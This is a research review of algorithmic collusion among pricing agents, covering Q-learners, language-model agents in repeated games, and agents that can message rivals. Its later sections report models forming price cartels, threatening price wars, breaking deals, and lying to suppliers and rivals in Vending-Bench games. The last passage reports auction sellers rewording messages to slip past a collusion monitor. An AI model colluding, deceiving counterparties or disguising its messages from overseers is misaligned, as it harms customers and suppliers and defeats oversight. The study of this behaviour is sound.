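When one seller cheated by cutting its price, Q-learners cut theirs by 1.3 times as much, so the cheater lost money. In the trading market, Q-learners also held back from large orders, going 86% of the way from competition to a cartel, but they didn't respond to cheating, so cheating was profitable. Q-learners that ignored the future held back even more. Tran and Yu attribute this restraint to a learning error. Random trades sometimes make a large order look bad, and the program then stops trying large orders. When the researchers let it learn what every possible order would have earned, the restraint disappeared.

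Similar errors can raise prices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a pricing experiment in which programs that learned only from the prices they had charged ended up pricing above the competitive level. Prices fell to the competitive level when the programs also learned what other prices would have earned.

#### Trained language models

Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, an even smaller model, by rewarding it for its profits. Before training, it charged far more than a monopolist would, regardless of its rival's price. After training against copies of itself, it charged the fixed markup of 0.50, still regardless of its rival's price. A copy never systematically undercuts the other seller, so this training did not reward the model for responding to its rival's price.

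The model was trained against a seller that copied its last price, and it learned to keep its price high because the other seller would match any cut one round later. When the researchers paired the trained model with a copy of itself, both copies charged 2.00 and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit. But neither responded when the other cut its price, so the model had not learned to retaliate.

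The cheater charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10–25% in about half the rounds. A costly price war, with prices well below the competitive level, would have stopped the cheating for ten rounds, but the model learned to match the cuts instead. Matching raised its profit immediately, because the cheater usually went back to the monopoly price and the model was then the cheaper seller. Two copies of this model also charged 2.00 and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, but each matched the other's cuts. The model had learned this form of enforcement as a by-product of learning to exploit the cheater.

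The result was also fragile across training runs. In two of the nine runs, the agents drove each other's prices down to cost or below. The pairs in the other seven kept prices high, but a 10% price cut lost money in only four of them, and in two of those four the loss was small. With only nine runs, the true share of pairs in which such a cut loses money could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. Even where a 10% cut lost money, smaller cuts could be profitable. In the first run, cuts of up to 5% made money, while a 20% cut lost money.

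The price war would have earned the model about 5% more than matching did. But in each run the model tried a war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 replies to a cheat, too rarely to learn from. Tran and Yu then replaced one reply in ten with a war and trained the model as if it had chosen the war itself. The model learned to wage wars in all four runs, but in three of them its copies did so only in situations like those where the researchers had forced one.

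#### Models with only a prompt

Of the nine prompted models in the pricing market, only GPT-5.2 punished. Most of the others followed rules tied to the specific numbers they were shown. Multiplying currency amounts by ten changed the price index in six of seven set-ups with open models. In 140 tests of language-model traders that were not told to punish, 2 showed a significant response, fewer than the roughly three expected by chance.

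GPT-5.2 matched a 10% price cut in full, whereas a short-sighted seller would match 0.37 of it. Yet only two of its eight markets settled at cartel-like prices. In one of them, both sellers charged 1.81, and the aim of one agent's plan was "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium". The researchers restarted that market with the same notes but told the agents that only current profit counted. The agents then matched only 0.40 of the cut, about the same as a short-sighted seller. The written plan to match cuts affected GPT-5.2's prices only when future profit mattered.

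Most models' written responses were a poor guide to their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some open models mentioned them in up to 16% of theirs but never retaliated. Observed prices can also mislead. Fish and colleagues inferred retaliation partly from how GPT-4's prices followed its rival's earlier prices, but Tran and Yu found a stronger version of this pattern in a model told to ignore the future. They didn't test GPT-4, so it may still have punished its rival.

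These results don't rule out punishment by more capable agents. The trained models had at most 4 billion parameters and were trained on about 100,000 rounds, compared with millions for the Q-learners. The audit included leading models only from OpenAI and didn't test any agents with tools. Both markets leave out much of real trade, and a forced price cut lasting one round wouldn't reveal a seller that punishes only repeated cheating.

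### Do Q-learners really punish?

Even the Q-learners' response may not be a learned threat. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and then switched learning off. A one-round price cut triggered a price drop and lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues' account predicts. But when the researchers forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other usually still cut its price. Tran and Yu found the same in their Q-learners. Deterring price cuts doesn't obviously require punishing a rise, though in theory a rule could punish any departure from the agreed price.

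The return to high prices after a price war is also weaker evidence than it looks. Once learning stops, the two sellers' last prices fully determine their next ones. In 89% of pairs, all 225 possible combinations of last prices led back to the same price or repeating cycle, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable plan against each trained partner, considering plans that kept cheating for many rounds. On average, this plan earned 17.5% more than the program's own behavior. The gain was 10.4% in five pairs trained until they met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule.

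The disagreement is partly about what counts as enforcement. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcing high prices if it exceeds the short-sighted benchmark and a one-round price cut is unprofitable, whatever rule produced the response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ask whether any plan of cheating would be profitable, and by that standard only one of their 1,024 pairs was stable on both sides. Prices stayed high because the programs had stopped experimenting and never found the better plan. A rival that could work out that plan would have good reason to undercut.

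*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that even one-round price cuts were often profitable. Only about 36% of the cuts tested after 50,000 rounds were unprofitable. Most of the profitable ones gained less than 1%, so a program learning by trial and error could easily miss them.

### High prices without threats

*The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (Quanta Magazine, October 2025) describes theoretical work showing that a ban on algorithms that threaten rivals wouldn't be enough to prevent high prices, because punishment isn't the only way to sustain them.

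In this theory, a pricing algorithm's *regret* is how much more it would have earned per round by charging the best single price in every round. A *no-regret* algorithm guarantees that its regret shrinks toward zero over time, whatever the other seller does. A *no-swap-regret* algorithm also guarantees that it couldn't have gained much by replacing every use of one price with another, such as charging 0.6 whenever it had charged 0.7. Jason Hartline and two graduate students showed in 2024 that prices become competitive if both sellers use no-swap-regret algorithms.

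In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues asked what happens if only one seller does. In their simplest market, the seller with the lower price gets every customer, production costs nothing and customers will pay up to 1. Competition would push the price close to 0, while a monopolist would charge 1.

Suppose one seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm. The other seller picks a random price between 0 and 1 in every round and never reacts to the learner. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. Its average earnings are highest at p = 0.5, so the learner settles there and earns 0.25. The random seller undercuts it half the time, at an average price of 0.25, and earns 0.125 on average. Customers pay 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price.

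The random seller can do better by favoring high prices. Suppose its price exceeds p with probability c/p, for any p from a minimum of c up to 1, so that it charges exactly 1 with probability c. The learner then earns p × c/p = c on average at any price in that range, and a slightly higher chance of prices near 1 is enough to make it charge just below 1. The random seller undercuts it in all the rounds where it doesn't charge 1 itself, and earns c·ln(1/c) on average over all rounds. This is largest at c = 1/e, or about 0.37. Each seller then earns about 0.37, and customers pay about 0.74, almost three-quarters of the monopoly price.

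Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed nearly the same numbers for markets with up to 200 possible prices. Their general proof guarantees only that both sellers earn at least a small, fixed fraction of the monopoly profit, however small the steps between prices. It applies if the second seller does at least as well as it would with uniformly random prices.

They also prove that this can be a Nash equilibrium. If the learner uses a no-swap-regret algorithm and the other seller draws its prices from the best fixed distribution, neither can gain more than a negligible amount per round by switching to any other algorithm. The seller with the fixed distribution can't threaten the learner, because it never reacts to the learner's prices. So high prices can persist without threats, even when each seller maximises its own profit.

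Hartline told Quanta Magazine that this isn't collusion, because "collusion is a two-way thing" and a single player must be able to avoid it on its own. He would ban every pricing algorithm that lacks the no-swap-regret property, which regulators could check without seeing the code. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) argues that this check would catch the random seller, because the two sellers can't both pass it while prices stay high.

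The random seller, however, may be doing nothing obviously wrong. In hindsight, it could have earned nearly 1 per round by always charging slightly less than the learner. That calculation assumes the learner would have kept its price near 1, but the learner would have responded. Aaron Roth, one of the researchers behind the theorem, also points out that a seller can have regret by being "kind of dumb", and that pricing badly has not historically been illegal.

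Some simple pricing rules are hard to classify as either threats or habits. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* gives the example of a retailer whose program always undercuts a rival by $3. The rival gains little from cutting its price, because the retailer's price quickly follows. In the model in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, the faster firm typically charges less than the slower one and earns more. The $3 rule could count as enforcement under Tran and Yu's audit, because the audit tests how a seller responds, not why.

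### Choosing a remedy

A remedy that works when the threat of punishment holds prices up may do nothing when something else does, even though customers pay the same high price either way. Where retaliation supports the price, regulators could make price cuts harder for rivals to see, or restrict algorithms that respond to such cuts. Changing the agent's goal can also lower prices. GPT-5.2 priced at almost exactly the competitive level when it was prompted to consider only current profit, though a firm has little reason to write such a prompt.

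A ban on threats would not lower high prices that come from habit or error. Better information, a different model, or a rival willing to experiment might bring them down. A rival could gain by cutting its price by 10% against the trained model that never retaliated. A seller has its own reason to fix a mistake that also reduces its profit.

Changing partners may lower prices among Q-learners, at least temporarily. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from separate training runs, the average price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In an earlier test by Calvano and colleagues, the programs kept learning after they were paired with new partners. The sellers' profit index fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds. A new competitor or a retrained program could therefore lower prices without keeping them low permanently.

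A regulator would first have to find out whether the threat of punishment was keeping prices high. To run Tran and Yu's test on a deployed agent, it would need to put a copy of the agent in a simulated market. Otherwise, it could arrange price cuts in some real markets and compare those markets with similar ones left alone, though the results would be less precise.

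## Do language-model agents cooperate in repeated dilemmas, and does cooperation survive selection?

In the pricing experiments, agents had to find out how customers respond to prices, so an agent could set a high price by mistake as well as to avoid competing. The repeated prisoner's dilemma removes that ambiguity because the prompt can state every payoff. Researchers can then see how often a language model cooperates, how it responds when the other player defects, and what it does in the last round.

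### From GPT-4 to newer models

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in ten-round games. The prompt labelled the moves "F" and "J" to avoid loaded words. GPT-4 never cooperated again after a program defected in the first round, even though the program cooperated in the other nine. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance what the program would do, it defected in all ten rounds, which earned it the most points. But when they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it resumed cooperating in the third round.

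Newer models differ widely. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers and told them how many rounds each game would last. In the games that measured cooperation, the rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three models show the main patterns:

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | In round 10, the last | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected |
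|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% | 93% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% | 78% | 3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Under 3% | Under 3% | 2% | 1% |

Claude Opus 4.6 plays something close to Tit for Tat. In the last round, when nobody can retaliate, people typically cooperate 10–20% of the time, although theory predicts zero. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may just not reason backward from the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and then always defected, as one would expect if it cooperated only to keep the other player cooperating.

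Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro played only fixed programs, while GPT-5 Nano also played other language models. This difference in opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation rate, because the model almost never cooperated even when its opponent had just done so.

A newer version of a model can cooperate much more or much less than its predecessor. Cooperation rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash. It fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 6% with GPT-5 Mini, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time.

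### Selection among strategies

If users copy whichever agents earn the most, aggressive agents might spread by exploiting cooperative ones. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked each model to write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with one of three attitudes, aggressive, cooperative or neutral. They then turned the strategies into programs, 25 for each attitude. Each simulated agent had one attitude and, for each match of 1,000 rounds, drew one of the 25 programs for that attitude at random.

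To simulate selection, they used a *Moran process*, a model from population genetics. It repeats three steps:

1. All 12 agents play one another and add up their payoffs.
2. The simulation picks one agent to copy. An agent that earned twice as much is twice as likely to be the one.
3. The copy replaces an agent picked at random, regardless of payoff.

The process stops when every agent has the same attitude, and the researchers counted how often each attitude won. If all attitudes earned the same, each one's chance of winning would equal its starting share of the agents, so an attitude that began with 4 of the 12 agents would win a third of the time.

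With four agents of each attitude, an aggressive agent using GPT-4o's strategies earns an average of 22.8 points per round in total from its eleven opponents, while a cooperative or neutral one earns about 27.1. The simulation therefore copies an aggressive agent 29.6% of the time but removes one 33.3% of the time. This small disadvantage accumulates, and aggression won only 14% of the runs. With eight aggressive agents at the start, however, agents of every attitude earn about 21.4, because cooperators now meet mostly aggressive opponents. Selection then favors no attitude, and aggression won 66% of runs, almost exactly its starting share of two-thirds.

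Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using three styles of prompt and 500 runs per condition. With equal starting numbers, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. The neutral attitude won most often in the other two, once by only 4 runs out of 500. Neutral strategies cooperate almost as much as cooperative ones, so the share of runs that aggression won is more informative than the count of 10 out of 12:

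| Starting population | Chance that a move flips by mistake | Runs aggression won, across the 12 combinations | Expected if attitudes earned the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of each attitude | 0 | 2–27% | 33% |
| 4 of each attitude | 10% | 14–40% | 33% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 of each other | 0 | 12–65% | 67% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 of each other | 10% | 52–77% | 67% |

Without mistakes, selection worked against aggression in every combination. Mistakes helped aggression because an accidental defection looks like a deliberate one, and two players that follow Tit for Tat can keep punishing each other for it. In the 2025 experiment, pairs of cooperative Claude 3.5 Sonnet strategies earned 2.99 points per round without mistakes and 2.07 with them.

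Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its own strategies also helped aggression in most cases. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, aggression's share of wins rose from 2% to 23% in balanced populations, and from 12% to 59% when aggressive agents began as the majority. But the rewritten aggressive strategies were less hostile. Two of them earned 2.43 points per round against each other, up from 1.00 before the rewrite, when both defected. The attitude is an instruction to the model, so when the aggressive attitude wins, the surviving agents don't necessarily defect.

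### Larger groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested groups in which agents couldn't retaliate against a particular defector, as they could in a two-player game, because they saw only how many players had cooperated in the previous round. The study simulated 512 users whose agents ran strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each user told its agent to act either selfishly or for the group. After playing, each user compared earnings with a randomly chosen user and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if the other user had earned more. Selection was weak, since even the largest possible difference in earnings raised the chance of copying only from 50% to 73%.

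In one of the games, agents harvested a shared resource that regrows if they take little. In groups of 4, 56% of users ended up with the group-minded instruction, and total earnings reached 91% of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of 64, only 19% of users ended up with that instruction, and earnings reached 15% of the way. Selfish instructions also dominated the large groups in the other two games, one of which was a public-goods game.

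Group size matters partly because an agent that stops cooperating in a group of 64 punishes the other cooperators along with the cheats. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of group-minded agents, whose high earnings lead other agents to copy them. The experiment differs from the Moran studies in its games, models and copying rule, so group size may not be the only reason the results differ. But the researchers kept all three the same when they compared groups of 4 with groups of 64.

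### Programs that read each other

Cooperation might be easier to sustain if agents could check each other's plans. In an *open-source game*, each player submits a program that reads the other player's code before choosing a move. A program could then cooperate only with programs that would cooperate in return. If neither player can gain by replacing its own program, the two programs form a *program equilibrium*.

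Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had agents built on Kimi K2 write such programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of its own color and loses 2 when its rival takes a coin of that color. Each pair of agents played ten times, and in between, each agent could rewrite its program after seeing the other's latest code. The researchers told some agents to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other player, and some to use deception where it helped.

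They then used *replicator dynamics* to work out which type would spread. If type i makes up a share xᵢ of the population, its share changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ · (fᵢ − f̄),

where fᵢ is the type's average payoff against the current mix of types and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. A type with a 30% share that earns 2.5 when the population average is 2.0 grows at a rate of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. A type that earns less than average shrinks. Unlike the Moran process, this calculation leaves no room for luck, as if the population were extremely large.

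In the prisoner's dilemma, populations that started out mostly cooperative or mostly deceptive stayed that way. This dependence on the starting mix resembles founder control in ecology. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised payoff took over from every starting mix.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents did well in the prisoner's dilemma because strategies like Tit for Tat are easy to write as programs. Over the ten meetings, the agents' programs for that game became simpler. The Coin Game has no such well-known strategy, and a program for it has to plan a route and predict where the rival will go. An agent that refuses to take its rival's coins may therefore give up points without a reliable way to punish a rival that takes the agent's coins.

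Access to the other program's code seems to have mattered less during play than one would expect from the design. Programs examined the opponent's code most in the first meeting, and later versions relied more on the history of play. These results all come from two-player games and a single model.

### Fairness or self-interest?

Yao and colleagues studied agents that had more than two moves to choose from. Besides the network bidding game described earlier, they had agents built on Google's Gemini Pro play a game in which each agent chooses how much to produce. If two agents produce x₁ and x₂, agent 1 earns x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂), so each agent's output lowers the other's profit. At the Nash equilibrium, each produces 5 and earns 25. If each produced 3.75, each would earn about 28.1.

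In one game, both agents started with an output of 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both produced 3.75. In a later test, the researchers forced the rival to raise its output to 5.625, and the agent produced 5 in response. Its most profitable response was about 4.7, so it gave up a little profit to punish the rival. When the researchers then forced the rival's output down to 2.5, the agent went back to 3.75.

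Yao and colleagues attribute this restraint to fairness, because in their written reasoning the agents compared profits and tried to equalise them. The researchers describe each agent as if it were maximising

own profit + θ · (the other's profit) − (γ/2) · (difference in output)².

In the formula, θ measures concern for the other agent and γ measures dislike of unequal output. When γ is 0, two agents produce 5 each if both have θ = 0, and 3.75 each if both have θ = 1. The researchers estimated θ and γ from what the agents did in each round. With two adjustable numbers, the formula can fit almost any choice, so a good fit is weak evidence that the agents cared about fairness.

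The agents' behavior at the end of the game suggests self-interest more than fairness. One agent raised its output to 4.5 in the ninth round, and an agent chose the most profitable response to its rival in the tenth and final round. An agent that valued fairness for its own sake would have less reason to stop cooperating once nobody could retaliate. Affonso found the same pattern in the prisoner's dilemma, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's cooperation fell to zero in the last round.

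The prompt also mattered in the network game. It told agents that everyone would benefit from lower bids, suggested signalling cooperation with a low bid, and advised them to punish exploitation. Agents told to consider only the current round settled at the Nash equilibrium. The experiment shows that agents can carry out a cooperative plan, but not that they would come up with one.

### When identical agents defect together

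Cooperation can also collapse because the agents are too similar. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could send each other messages. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic's explanation is that agents with the same model, software and context tend to make the same choices. Anthropic gives no figures for this game and doesn't say whether the agents knew which round was last.

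If they did know, that could explain the result, because copies of an agent that cooperates until the last round and then defects, as Gemini 3 Pro did, would all defect together. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026), agents could exchange messages but weren't told that the game would end after 15 rounds. Cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through the last round. The study included seven different models, however, so the hidden ending may not be the only reason cooperation lasted. These figures exclude blank answers, which the researchers' software had originally replaced with fixed moves.

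Copies that follow a cooperative rule cooperate with each other, so similarity doesn't in itself favor defection. But selection can't improve a population of identical agents, because the Moran process spreads a better strategy only if at least one agent already uses it.

### Do the models just know the game?

Language models have almost certainly encountered the prisoner's dilemma and Tit for Tat in their training data. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), a critique of an experiment on how agents form shared conventions, argues that a model in such a game may just be reproducing published findings. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the experimenters defend their choice of game but accept that the risk is real for other games. They had informally asked models about the ultimatum game, in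 which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer. Most of the models gave answers that cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

Changing the payoffs can show whether a model is relying on memory. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o never defected in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the rewards flipped, it defected 70% of the time when it answered directly, but 35% when it reasoned in writing first. In that reasoning, it identified the game as a prisoner's dilemma and wrongly carried over some of the usual payoffs.

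Newer models may be less prone to this mistake. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 always cooperated in a game where cooperation was the most profitable choice. But a model that cooperated out of habit would have done the same, so this test can't show whether the models cooperated because it was profitable.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner provide better evidence that models can work out what a strategy does. They asked models whether each of 239 programs would always cooperate with a cooperative opponent. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly for 88% of the programs when they had their original names and comments, and for 84% after the researchers removed the comments and scrambled the names.

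*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason, on the grounds that they face new rivals, adapt their explanations to those rivals, and have distinct styles of play. The distinct styles are weak evidence of reasoning, since different training could also produce them.

Whether a strategy comes from memory may not matter for predicting what agents will do in practice, as long as the model recognises when to use it. In the 2025 experiment, Willis and colleagues disguised the dilemma as situations such as a trade negotiation, and the models still wrote strategies from game theory. But the disguise seems to have weakened cooperation in most models. In Zúñiga Bolívar's results, aggression won more often with the disguised prompt than with the standard one for all four newer models. The largest increase was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 24% to 65% when aggressive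 agents started as the majority. Of the two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern, while GPT-4o's results were mixed.

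## What changes when rivals can talk to each other?

Most of the agents described so far could communicate only through their prices or moves. If they can also send messages, they can agree on a price openly, but a seller that has promised to hold its price can still earn more in that round by undercutting. Game theorists call such a promise *cheap talk*, because it doesn't change the payoffs and nobody enforces it.

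Cheap talk can still matter in a repeated game. Patient sellers could sustain many different prices, and communication lets one seller propose a price, so they don't have to find a shared one by trial and error.

In August 2026, Anthropic described a pricing game that three to eight Claude agents played with and without a private channel. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had the channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate "who covers which niches", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. Keppo and colleagues' sellers, which could not communicate, took about 200 rounds or more to settle on prices. This comparison is rough, because the games differ and agreeing on a price floor is easier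 than keeping to it.

Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They still matched each other's prices to the penny, using a public board that listed the prices. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but it doesn't report how high the matched prices were. That matters because competition also produces identical prices, close to the wholesale cost, if customers buy from the cheapest seller.

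### Vending machines at the same location

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a longer test that shows what happens after the agents make a deal. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The model is told in its prompt that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

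In Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Vending-Bench, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but each is scored on its own balance.

In an early 2026 game, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. According to Inc., Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel and told one rival that it was already working with "Owen Johnson", the name GPT-5.2 traded under. Opus 4.7 and an early version of Claude Mythos also formed cartels in Andon Labs' tests.

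*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, May 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did so less often. In one game it considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, decided that the rules didn't forbid coordinating prices, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It later wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". It also often threatened other agents with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

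Some of Opus 4.8's high prices were unrelated to a cartel. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, but Opus 4.8 priced Coke well above its rivals and kept the price there even after sales stopped, justifying it as "premium positioning".

In the five games described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, but GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. The share of its emails that were about coordination was also more than twice as high as Opus 4.8's.

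Five games is a small sample, so Andon Labs also ran the two Claude models in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

Fable 5 started the cartels but finished behind both rivals in the Arena. It also used messages for more than seeking mutual restraint. In one case, it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

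### The $2.15 agreement

The July game brought together Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. In the TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

A simplified calculation shows why the deal was so fragile. Suppose the three machines sell 300 bottles a day between them and every customer buys the cheapest. At a shared price of $2.15, each machine sells 100 bottles and earns $65. A machine that charges $2.14 sells all 300 and earns $192, a gain of $127. If the others match that price the next day, each machine earns $64, which is $1 a day less than under the deal, so the gain would take 127 days to disappear. If the others started a price war that pushed prices down to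 cost, it would disappear in two days.

The agreement also made cheating more profitable. Undercutting a rival that charges $2.15 earns far more than undercutting one that charges close to $1.50. An agent that intends to cheat therefore has a reason to propose a high price floor, and its rivals can't tell from the message whether it intends to honor it.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same game, describes the aftermath. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day it accused Sol of manipulation, but said it wouldn't report Sol to the management because Sol's behavior was competitive, not fraudulent. When Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the management and asked for Opus 5 to be fined or disqualified. The management address always replied that it had received the report and might or might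 not act on it, and it never intervened. So nobody would enforce a deal between the agents or punish them for making one.

Sol finished the game with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) instead puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, which was its average when it ran a machine alone.

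### Models that turned deals down

Two months later, Andon Labs ran four Arena games with newer models and found no collusion. Claude Opus 5 had proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games, but Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time (*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026).

The change didn't extend to honesty in general. Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers and refused customers refunds. In one email it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as what its previous distributor had charged. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers, and Grok lied to rivals as well.

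The balances give no clear sign that cartels made their members richer:

| Model | Average when alone | Arena balance | Arena balance as a share of solo average | Cartels in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | 63% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | 77% | Yes, then cheated |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 88% | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 73% | No |
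| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 75% | No |

Opus 5 formed cartels but kept the least of what it had earned alone, whereas one would expect it to keep more if cartels protected profits. However, the models that formed cartels faced different rivals from the other models, and a model's balance also depends on how well it buys and stocks its machine, so the comparison can't show what the same models would have earned without their deals.

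### Switching the messages off

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of communication by comparing the same market of GPT-4.1 agents with and without messages between sellers. Five sellers and five buyers traded a metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. In the version with messages, each seller could send one to all the other sellers every round. The prompt told sellers to maximize profit but didn't suggest using the messages to collude.

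The researchers ran ten sessions of each version. They also tested two kinds of pressure on sellers that could talk. In some sessions, a "message from the CEO" warned sellers that they would be "decommissioned" if they didn't maintain healthy margins. In others, an overseer read the sellers' messages, and sellers risked losing their licence if it caught them colluding.

| Version | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Estimated trades, of 150 possible |
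|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and CEO's warning | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and CEO's warning | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The last column divides total profit by the average profit per trade, so it is only approximate.

When sellers could message each other, they asked for higher prices, and their asking prices converged during the session. But many of the buyers, which were also language models, refused to pay. Sales fell by almost half, and the sellers earned less in total than sellers who couldn't talk. Buyers lost more than sellers did, as their estimated combined gain from trade fell from about $980 to about $410. These differences are uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals with and without messages overlap for both prices and profits.

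The evidence that talk increased coordination is firmer, though it depends on another model's judgement. GPT-4.1 mini read each seller's private reasoning, but not the messages, and scored it from 1 to 4 for signs of coordination. Scores were significantly higher when sellers could talk. The scores barely varied when GPT-4.1 mini rated the same text ten times, but they could still be consistently wrong.

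Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it lies halfway between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value. But all five pairs could trade profitably at any price between $80 and $100, so competition alone wouldn't single out $90. A price above $90 could result from either hard bargaining or collusion.

### More stable, or easier to see?

Messages clearly helped agents reach an agreement quickly, but it is less certain whether they help agents keep it. A warning by email can single out the offender, while a silent price cut hits every seller in the market and may itself look like cheating. When Opus 4.8 threatened a price war, it named the offender and asked it to "restore your benchmark prices", so the other cartel members knew whom the threat was meant for and how the offender could avoid it.

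A threat works only if the other agent believes it, though, and the $2.14 price cut came right after an explicit agreement. The agents that all defected together in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma could also send messages, so communication doesn't guarantee cooperation. A more direct test would force a price cut in an Arena game, as Tran and Yu did in their own game, and compare the rivals' responses with and without email.

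Messages make collusion easier to detect. An email that proposes a price floor is evidence of an agreement, which matters because competition law generally treats agreements more harshly than prices that merely move together. Anthropic's agents left no such evidence when they matched prices through the public board. Counting proposals and acceptances can therefore understate how much agents hold back from competing, because an agent that refuses every invitation could still follow its rivals' prices.

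Monitoring the messages can also change how agents write them. One seller in the auction planned to seem open to sharing information "without signaling collusion or price fixing". If the overseer gave a message its highest score for collusion, all sellers had to keep their messages to five characters. Some then sent "wait" or a single downward arrow.

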